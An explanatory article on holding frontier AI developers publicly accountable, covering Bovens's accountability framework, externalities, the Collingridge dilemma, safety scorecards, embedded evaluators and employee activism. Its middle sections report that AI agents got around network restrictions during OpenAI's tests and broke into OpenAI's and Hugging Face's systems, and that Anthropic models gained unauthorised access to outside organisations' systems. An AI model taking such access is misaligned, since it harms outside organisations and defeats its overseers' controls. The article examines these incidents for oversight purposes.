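# Public Accountability of Frontier AI Developers and the Politics of Disruptive Technology

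## What it means to hold an AI developer to account

Public accountability of frontier AI developers concerns whether outsiders can make these companies explain what they do with their AI systems, and impose consequences when the explanation is bad. Frontier AI developers are the handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. One such model can write software, screen job applicants and answer medical questions, so one company's decision can affect hospitals, schools and banks that had no part in it.

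Frontier AI developers largely decide for themselves what to train, when to release it and what to tell the public. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points to earlier, less visible choices that can make a release all but inevitable, such as which tests the staff ran and which incidents they filed as minor. The large developers publish safety frameworks that set out how they will test for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. But each company writes its own framework, judges whether it has kept to it, and can rewrite it. Governments have begun to limit some of the companies' choices, but people who live beside a data center or lose work to a model still have little say in any of them.

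### Accountability and its lookalikes

People use "accountability" for almost anything they approve of. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower definition: a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a single journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

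Bovens says that an accountable actor "may" face consequences because that possibility, even if no consequences are ever imposed, separates an actor under scrutiny from one that merely provides information. He preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but still wins redress, and because the forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste, and parliament can then put pressure on the minister. Even damage to an actor's public image counts. This generous standard matters a great deal for AI because many critics of the developers have little power beyond publicity.

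Bovens had European public bodies in mind, and the scheme fits private companies less neatly. Voters delegate power to a parliament, which delegates it to ministers, so ministers answer to parliament and parliament answers to voters. Nobody delegated power to OpenAI in this way, but the scheme still applies, because courts and professional bodies also hold actors to account without having appointed them. The company's obligation to explain itself must instead come from a statute, a contract, or a promise it made. Bovens was unsure about civil society, meaning the watchdogs, campaign groups and charities outside government and business. These groups often cannot judge or punish, and Bovens left open, as an empirical question, how far they provide full accountability.

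Suppose a developer reviews its test logs and finds that its model broke into the computers of several outside firms. It publishes a long and candid report, declares the problem fixed and ships its next model on schedule. No law required the report, nobody else may see the logs, and nobody can hold up the release. The developer has been transparent, but Bovens (2007), in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance*, treats transparency only as a precondition of accountability. The staff may also have behaved responsibly, in the sense of taking their duties seriously, but a company can do that without owing anyone an account. Bovens points out that Dutch has separate words for the two ideas, *verantwoordelijkheid* for responsibility and *verantwoording* for the giving of an account.

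Control is different again because it means power over what the company does, including through orders, laws and financial incentives. A tax on harm, for instance, steers a company without anyone asking it to explain itself. The readers of the imagined report have no control either.

A similar case arose at Anthropic in 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the company scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The parallel is imperfect because an organisation whose systems are broken into can go to the police or a lawyer regardless of what the developer publishes.

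Two difficulties in Bovens's account of accountability are serious for AI. The first is that actors explain their conduct after the fact. Accountability shapes decisions in advance only when actors anticipate it, as when a minister who expects hard questions adjusts a policy beforehand. Anticipation does less where the harm would be irreversible, because accountability afterwards may be of no use. The second difficulty is what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what. A forum can hold responsible the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member equally, or each person in proportion to what they did. Bovens finds the last of these the fairest, but it requires someone to have recorded each person's contribution.

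### Who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues, researchers in Sweden and Britain, want every AI developer to answer three questions in public. Who inside the organisation can block a decision, and who is accountable for approving it? Who outside the organisation checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check the result?

They say that in most laboratories outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. This describes the evaluators whom developers admit by agreement, but doesn't address what a government can do with the law.

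They have a case about the speed of checking. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got around network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and security tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, an outside company. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. One incident cannot establish a general rate, as the paper acknowledges, but two months is a long time for people with full access to the logs.

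An acceptable answer, on their terms, names the person responsible for the decision, gives a date and a number that someone else could measure, and identifies a power to stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never tested that power should admit it.

The paper's distinction between answerability and accountability is its most useful part for judging other schemes. A log of who decided what, and on what evidence, provides answerability, which is a duty to explain with no power behind it. The log supports accountability only if the explanation can lead to a correction, a repair, a change in the institution or a penalty. A log can also fail when staff enter an objection after the decision, because the file then shows dissent that had no chance of altering anything. For this reason, the paper gives less weight to how often someone pressed stop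 than to how many decisions changed after a challenge.

By that test, the paper's own first step falls short. It asks developers only to publish for now, which provides only answerability. The paper more or less concedes this by calling publication a start. It chooses this step because one company can take it alone, without slowing down or revealing what its models can do, and it leaves binding contracts and statutes for later.

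They support their remedies mostly by analogy with fifty older mechanisms, such as referees and bank supervisors, and to their credit they include the failures. The Swiss financial regulator, for example, had broad powers over Credit Suisse and years of misgivings about it, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. The questions would be worth asking even if none of the remedies worked. Three of the four authors also work on tools for this kind of decision review, an interest they disclose.

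### The costs that fall on outsiders

Outsiders have a claim to question AI developers because some of the costs fall on them. An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who did not choose it and is not reflected in the price. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes the benefits of innovation as usually concrete, immediate and private, and its harms as diffuse, delayed and collective. AI's external costs are physical, economic, financial or safety-related, and some are much easier for outsiders to see than others.

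The physical effects come from data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run the models. Data centers use electricity and water, and the generators or power stations that supply them can pollute the air. A neighbour can often check these effects against a bill, a permit or an air monitor.

The economic costs fall on workers who lose their jobs to the models, and on writers and artists whose work helped train systems that now compete with them. Whether these costs count as externalities is open to dispute. Economists usually separate harms like smoke from harms that work through prices. They do so because when a cheaper rival takes a shop's customers, the customers gain much of what the shopkeeper loses. Most job losses from automation are of this second kind. They may still be large and unfair, but the argument for compensation then rests on who bears the loss rather than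 on a market failure. For writers and artists, a lot depends on whether the law entitles them to payment for the use of their work.

Safety harms come from misuse, when someone uses a model for fraud, hacking or weapons, and from loss of control, when a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot easily stop it. Hugging Face suffered a small harm of this kind. These harms are the hardest for anyone other than the developer to judge, because most of the evidence is in logs that the developer owns.

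A financial externality would arise if the AI boom, the surge of investment in AI companies, chips and data centers since late 2022, ended in a crash. It would fall on taxpayers who fund a rescue and on workers at unrelated firms hurt when lenders pull back, but not on investors who lose money they chose to risk. The sums are large enough to make this a practical concern. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

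Benefits can also spill over. A drug that researchers find with AI's help may be worth far more to patients than the AI developer earns from it, so a rule that counted only the harms would get the balance wrong.

### Disruption, and why control comes late

People call AI a "disruptive technology" in two largely unrelated senses. Joseph Bower and Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School introduced the business sense in 1995. *What is disruptive innovation?* (Hutt, 2016) describes a small company that starts by selling a cheaper and at first worse product to customers whom the leading firms neglect. The company improves the product until mainstream customers switch, while the leading firms spend those years refining products for their best customers. Netflix displaced the video rental chain Blockbuster in this way.

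The theory is less well supported than its fame suggests. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports on a survey of and interviews with experts on 77 cases that Christensen and a co-author had used as examples. According to the experts, only seven showed all four of the theory's main elements. Christensen himself complained that people misuse the word "disruption" to justify whatever they already wanted to do.

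In the looser political sense, a technology is disruptive when it unsettles laws, livelihoods and institutions faster than the people in charge of them can respond. Biber, Light and colleagues (2017), in *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption*, apply the term "policy disruption" to business innovations from the Model T to Airbnb. The ride-hailing company Uber is the standard political example, but Christensen denied that it was disruptive by his stricter definition, because it went after people who already took taxis and its service was no worse.

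The British scholar David Collingridge explained in 1980 why the political kind of disruption is hard to manage, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society could still change its course but does not know enough about the harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are plain, but "control has become costly and slow", a phrase from his book that Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes. By then people have built businesses, jobs and habits around the technology and will defend it.

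Writers who cite the dilemma tend to skip Collingridge's proposed response to it. Genus and Stirling recover his advice, which was to prefer decisions that people can correct later and to keep several technical options open. A system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large units that depend on specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure. Frontier AI has developed in the way Collingridge warned against, with a few companies and enormous data centres.

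*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues from the decades since 1980 that the dilemma makes control harder but not hopeless. Regulators caught up with much air and water pollution because even a novel factory emits substances that chemists already understand. Civil aviation and nuclear power became safe, on the article's reading, because a fairly small number of competent operators built in many layers of backup. Control has worked less well where a technology does harm in a new way, where the risk depends on social and political responses, or where the technology is a broad and ill-defined capability.

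That record suggests the dilemma is more serious for some AI harms than for others. A data center's effects on power, water and air are familiar, and a regulator who fails to deal with them mainly lacks authority or will. Misuse and loss of control look much more like the bad cases, because a general-purpose model is about as broad and ill-defined a capability as anyone has sold.

Companies can also exploit the dilemma deliberately. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Pollman and Barry (2017) define the term as entering a business whose plan depends in significant part on changing the law. They document tactics such as operating in legal grey areas, growing "too big to ban" before regulators act, and recruiting customers to lobby for the company.

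Uber used all of these. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a cap on its growth in 2015, the company offered free rides to people who would join a protest at City Hall. It also added a "de Blasio" button to its app that consistently showed a predicted 25-minute wait under the mayor's plan, then sent users to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the cap, according to the 2016 draft of the article. But New York froze new licences for ride-hailing vehicles in 2018.

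Barry and Pollman do not simply condemn this conduct. Taxi rules protected a small group of licence holders at the expense of everyone who wanted a ride, and passengers had little reason to organise until a company made it easy. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking (2024)* goes further and finds overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback in such conduct. But Barry and Pollman expect the likely overall effect to be a government more responsive to business, and a company will use its users' political influence for its own interests.

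The comparison with AI holds only in part. Uber faced detailed rules that restricted its business. Frontier developers mostly started before rules were written for them, so their stake has been in what the first rules would contain. Growing large before regulators act helps a company in either position.

### Four questions for any method

Efforts to hold an AI developer to account can look as different as a letter from employees, a lawsuit, a scorecard and a zoning fight. We can compare them by asking who demands answers, what they can see, who judges the company, and what happens to it as a result.

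Accountability depends first on who has standing to demand an answer. A court can compel a developer to reply, but a campaign group can only request it. With AI, the main constraint is often what the asker can see, since outsiders may have only what the developer chose to publish. It also matters whether the person or body judging the answer is independent of the company, and whether anyone set the standard before the company answered. Consequences for the company range from none, to embarrassment, to a fine, a delayed release or a changed decision.

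Different people can question a developer, observe what it does and judge it. An employee may see a danger, a journalist may report it, and a court may rule on it years later. A method of accountability that looks weak on its own can still provide something another method lacks, as long as someone later in the process has the power to act.

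## Scorecards, academic research and outside evaluators

Civil society groups and academics usually start from a developer's written statement, such as its safety framework or a claim about what its model can do. They check it against whatever evidence they can get and publish the result. They cannot fine a developer or delay a model, so they depend on other people to act on what they publish, such as a corporate customer who asks the developer hard questions, a lawmaker looking for a standard to copy, or an engineer choosing between two job offers.

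### Grading the companies

The best-known scorecard is probably the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains, and gave it to seven outside reviewers. Six work at universities, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The seventh, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Reviewers graded the domains they knew, using fixed standards rather than a curve, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

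Anthropic received the highest overall grade of the nine companies, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades were lowest for "existential safety", which covers preparation for systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Six companies got an F in that category, and none got higher than a D+.

The reviewers complained that safety frameworks often lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives. They also criticised several companies whose business decisions and stance on legislation did not match their public reassurances about safety. Military use was a new indicator this year. The Future of Life Institute recounts that journalists pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario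 Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system.

These grades are informed opinions, mostly about companies' documentation. The institute relied on public documents and on a survey that five of the nine companies answered. It admits that it could not verify individual claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful. A developer that disclosed little would therefore score badly even if it were careful, and well-written reports might earn a careless developer a higher grade than it deserved.

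The institute also organised an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement, and another is whether the company filled in the institute's survey. Those two indicators can't explain an F, but a company can fairly object to losing marks because it declined to endorse the institute's own statement.

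*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses 12 companies' frameworks and excludes everything else they had published, which makes it easier to check than a broader study. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries like aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The researchers published the quotation and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company can point to the exact line it disputes.

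Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. That makes it harder to argue that the standard is impossible to meet, although even this company would miss nearly half the marks.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (score out of 4.3) | Framework study, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
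| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | not scored |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | not scored |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not scored |
| G42 | not graded | 24% |
| Microsoft | not graded | 18% |
| Amazon | not graded | 18% |
| NVIDIA | not graded | 16% |
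| Magic | not graded | 11% |
| Naver | not graded | 10% |
| Cohere | not graded | 8% |

Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI in the framework study depends on the weighting. Stelling and colleagues gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. OpenAI beat Anthropic on identification and analysis, but Anthropic came first overall, largely because it scored 49% on governance to OpenAI's 35%. Without governance, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%, and it would still lead if governance counted for less than roughly a fifth of the total instead of a quarter. The companies near the bottom stay there either way, so the weighting affects which company ranks first more than it affects the general finding.

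G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, would drop from third place to fifth if governance were left out of the scoring. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Even if everyone scored honestly, a framework written with the evaluator's help will tend to fit the evaluator's criteria.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures only what companies disclose about matters such as their training data, computing power and how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, but the two averages are not strictly comparable because the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The largest frontier developers scored in the middle. The researchers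 suggested that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one.

The record since then gives that idea some support. Stelling and colleagues cite research in which companies often responded to public assessment, particularly when their reputation affected hiring or relations with regulators. Between the last two editions of the AI Safety Index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and published a fuller framework, though new laws requiring such documents may explain this just as well as the grades do. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and did not return the survey, and a scorecard's publisher cannot force a company to keep taking part.

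### How a company rewrites its own promise

Scorecards also depend on promises staying the same long enough for someone to test them. In earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic called this the first pledge of its kind, and the pledge was supposed to apply whatever competitors did.

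Anthropic dropped much of that unilateral pledge in Version 3.0, released in February 2026. The new text separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes a pause depend heavily on how far ahead Anthropic is and what its rivals are doing. The company added other commitments, including regular public Risk Reports, a published list of safety goals and outside review of some reports.

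Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace, which could make everyone less safe. It also argued that tests often can't establish whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that one company cannot reach the highest levels of security without government help. These arguments have considerable merit. No outsider could enforce the old pledge anyway, and it is better for a company to admit that it no longer expects to keep a promise than to leave the promise on its website.

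Critics reply that the pledge was valuable because it didn't depend on competitors. A promise to pause doesn't constrain a company while its models are weak, so revising it as the models become dangerous removes it just when it would start to matter. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises of a unilateral pause. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and asked Anthropic to reverse the change. Stelling and colleagues, who scored the earlier version 2.2, had already warned that companies which measure risk relative to competitors could lower their standards together.

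The critics have the stronger argument about accountability, even if Anthropic is right about the race. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's board approved changes to the policy and consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body the company had set up. No customer, regulator or member of the public could block a change, though Anthropic did give its reasons publicly this time, which let people dispute them. Stelling and colleagues ask companies to publish a log that justifies each revision, because otherwise outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from backsliding.

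### What academics can test from outside

Academics can assess a company's claims more reliably when they concern a finished product. One example is Google's claim of an "operating system for $916", which Sayash Kapoor and colleagues reviewed in May 2026. An outsider can ask whether the software runs, whether the price includes failed attempts and staff time, and how much of the code existed beforehand. Readers can follow the answers without knowing Google's intentions.

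Other claims are much harder to check because the evidence never leaves the company. An academic with an ordinary account can test the released model with its filters on, but cannot see the company's internal versions, its training logs, or the incidents it judged minor. Companies sometimes grant deeper access, but they choose who gets it and can end it whenever they like.

Limited computing power is another obstacle for academics. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones in 2021. Academics can study small models and hope the results carry over to larger ones, but they cannot repeat a frontier training run to check whether the developer described it correctly.

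Researchers who test models also risk losing their accounts or receiving a lawyer's letter. To find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack, a researcher has to ask it to, and the company's terms of use may forbid that. People who look for flaws in ordinary software have reporting channels, legal protections and cash rewards. After an October 2024 workshop, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy noted that outside testers of general-purpose AI did not yet have the same. Many speakers at the workshop wanted "safe harbors", which are promises not to punish people who test in good faith.

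Company funding creates a subtler problem, because it can influence which questions academics study. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of AI professors at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could determine had received money from large technology companies. A grant does not make a finding false, but a department that relies on a company for money, computing credits and jobs for its students has reason to choose questions that won't annoy the company, and nobody can see the studies the department decided not to do.

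### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with access inside a developer similar to an employee's. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators and cited the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, as the first to get this level of access. Anthropic explained that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish information that would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so the evaluators would read that information on the public's behalf.

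Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They examine internal material and write up their conclusions. Anthropic reads the draft and can require redactions, but it cannot veto publication. The French technology site Clubic stated in the headline of Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company would not be able to silence them.

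The limits of that became clear three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR shared its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

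The exercise still turned up something that no outside academic could have found. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the gap between two versions of an Anthropic report from August. In the public version, Anthropic said its research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was more or less accurate, but it gave people the wrong impression of how close Anthropic was to the important figure of two.

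Readers of METR's assessment have to rely on METR's account of the redacted evidence. That is better than relying on Anthropic's account if METR is independent, which some critics deny. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published a month before the October announcement, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, too many ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an auditor with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

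The criticism about authority is hard to answer, but the claim of capture looks weaker after November. The evaluator opened its report by saying that the company had removed most of the best evidence, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do.

OpenAI announced its own version in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with four assessors: METR again; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside neural networks. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Four assessors with different specialties should catch more problems than one would, but OpenAI has a say in which questions they ask because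 it must agree to the scope.

None of these agreements gives an evaluator the power to stop a release. Bank supervisors can insist on changes because a regulator with legal powers backs them, but METR and the four assessors at OpenAI are there only because the companies invited them. They can look, ask questions and publish. If they find that a model is dangerous and the company disagrees, the company may release it anyway, and the evaluators can then say so in public, subject to redaction. The arrangement therefore lets outsiders see much more but gives them little power to act, which is the complaint Rosenbacke and colleagues make about outside checks in general.

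In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on real decisions. Apollo proposes that a developer state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or refute in public. This would make it harder for a company to respond to a bad finding by saying it had never promised otherwise.

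### Two letters on what evaluators need

Two open letters tried to set terms for this work while the companies were still drafting them. The first, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), came out on September 18 with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. It has five demands:

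- Companies should not own, govern or do other significant business with their evaluators, or make any payment depend on the findings.
- They should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board and publish their evidence, subject only to a time-limited redaction process for a short list of critical interests, such as intellectual property and security.
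- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that will survive a bad report.
- Access should match that of the company's own highly privileged employees.

The second letter, *Trust Needs Evidence*, came in October from researchers at two American think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations. Its 141 signatories include academics, company staff and government representatives. In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, Pielemeier (2026) compares the two evaluation letters with two others, including the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Pielemeier, both respond to the industry's own calls for scrutiny, but *Trust Needs Evidence* places more emphasis on shared standards that would make results comparable between countries.

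The emphasis differs because each letter addresses a different way an evaluation can fail. The forum's conditions mostly concern companies that withhold information from evaluators or punish them for honesty. Shared standards address cases where an evaluator has every document but produces results nobody else can use, because another team would have run different tests and defined "safe" differently. A Brookings article, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), had raised the second concern in its title a month earlier. Companies could satisfy either letter while failing the other, and Pielemeier takes the small overlap between signatories as a sign that the field is poorly coordinated.

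The arrangements so far meet the forum's list only in part. Anthropic gave METR deep access and kept no veto, but it could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the letter's short list. Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture had announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the demand that evaluators have no other significant business with the company.

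The forum has an independence problem of its own. Transluce's *Governance* page says that Transluce founded and chairs it, and two months after the letter Transluce became one of OpenAI's assessors. People who do this work know best what it requires, but they also gain if companies accept the idea. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how staff and board members move among the forum's twelve member organisations and the AI companies, and how much of the funding comes from donors in the effective altruism movement, a philanthropic community with a strong interest in AI risk.

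A sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), examines the forum's longer standard, AEF-1, for loopholes. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These gaps look fixable with better drafting, but Bak-Coleman's point about future access is more serious. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the company, and disclosure does not remove that incentive. A funder or regulator could weaken it by choosing the evaluator and guaranteeing future access, but at present the company decides whom to invite.

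The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) raises the broader concern that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. A developer facing a lawsuit or a hostile committee could point to the evaluators in its office even if their agreed scope did not cover the harm in question. The forum's letter anticipates part of this concern by calling embedded evaluation a complement to wider public transparency and independent research. It does not ask for a power to block a release. The closest it comes is demanding direct contact with the board, which could stop a release if the evaluators persuaded it.

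## Employee letters, resignations, whistleblowing and unions

Many employees of frontier AI developers already have the access that an embedded evaluator has to negotiate for. They read the incident reports, know which tests a team skipped, and hear what executives say in private. They can also refuse to do the work. Employees have used these advantages in open letters, public resignations, disclosures to journalists and regulators, and attempts to form unions.

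### Why staff have leverage, and what weakens it

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and rival companies compete to hire them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, attributes top researchers' influence to this shortage, which pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep these researchers. Employees' complaints are also hard to dismiss as uninformed.

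The clearest recent example is a dispute over political donations at OpenAI. The company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a pro-AI super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections). One employee told Transformer that staff pressed the company's global affairs chief to clarify its links to the group at a tense meeting in May 2026 (*OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). On June 1 OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the group. Seven employees also gave more than $215,000 to a super PAC that supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules, according to Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. By the end of September Brockman had dropped a plan to give another $25 million. Lovely (2026) credits the staff in the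 title of *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*.

Employees probably deserve some of the credit. They also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting state regulation to supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. But people close to the companies told Curi that executives were adapting to a political backlash and to safety incidents at their own companies. OpenAI said its positions follow from what it sees in its technology. These were also political decisions, which are much easier for a company to change than a training run.

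Pay can weaken the position of staff as well as strengthen it. Researchers receive much of their pay as shares that vest over several years, so anyone who leaves early gives up a lot of money. A contributor to *What if AI safety employees unionised*, an online discussion, struggles to imagine a large fraction of staff accepting that loss. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could have either effect, because employees who can sell their shares can more easily afford to quit, while those who keep them lose money if a public warning lowers the price.

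Confidentiality terms also constrain employees, who may be unable to describe a danger without revealing something their contract protects. On October 1 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information and said they had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) identifies them as safety researchers. A company that guards dangerous technology needs to punish real leaks, but outsiders can't tell such a dismissal from one that punishes dissent, and colleagues may decide it is safer to keep quiet.

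Finally, companies can replace employees who leave. If a less worried researcher replaces a worried one, the company loses some skill but no longer has to face an internal critic. Most tech workers never had the bargaining power of elite researchers, and AI has eroded what they did have, according to Jacobin's *Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026). Elite researchers may lose bargaining power too, because the companies are trying to automate AI research, and a developer that needs fewer researchers has less reason to fear losing them.

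### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested shares, and signatories could not mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign even though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After the story appeared, chief executive Sam Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

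The secrecy around OpenAI's ban on criticism by former staff probably harmed accountability more than the ban itself. Journalists and lawmakers who heard no criticism could reasonably have taken the silence as a good sign, because they didn't know that former staff had to stay silent to keep their shares.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to tolerate open criticism. Their boldest request was that companies not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law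 would do little for them because it mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal.

Exit agreements may still be a problem. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) summarises a New York Magazine feature based on interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. One of its main points is that a company may let departing staff keep vested shares only if they sign a non-disparagement agreement. The eight left in different years, so this could partly describe the terms that OpenAI has since dropped.

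### Pacing the Frontier

More than 1,100 employees of rival AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The statement argues that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which could make capabilities grow faster than anyone can understand or control. It adds that society may then need to buy time, but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has yet built the means to slow down together.

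The signatories' one request is that the US government back an international effort to build the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without stopping them. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode supported the initiative, according to Allwork.Space's *More than 1100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort* (2026).

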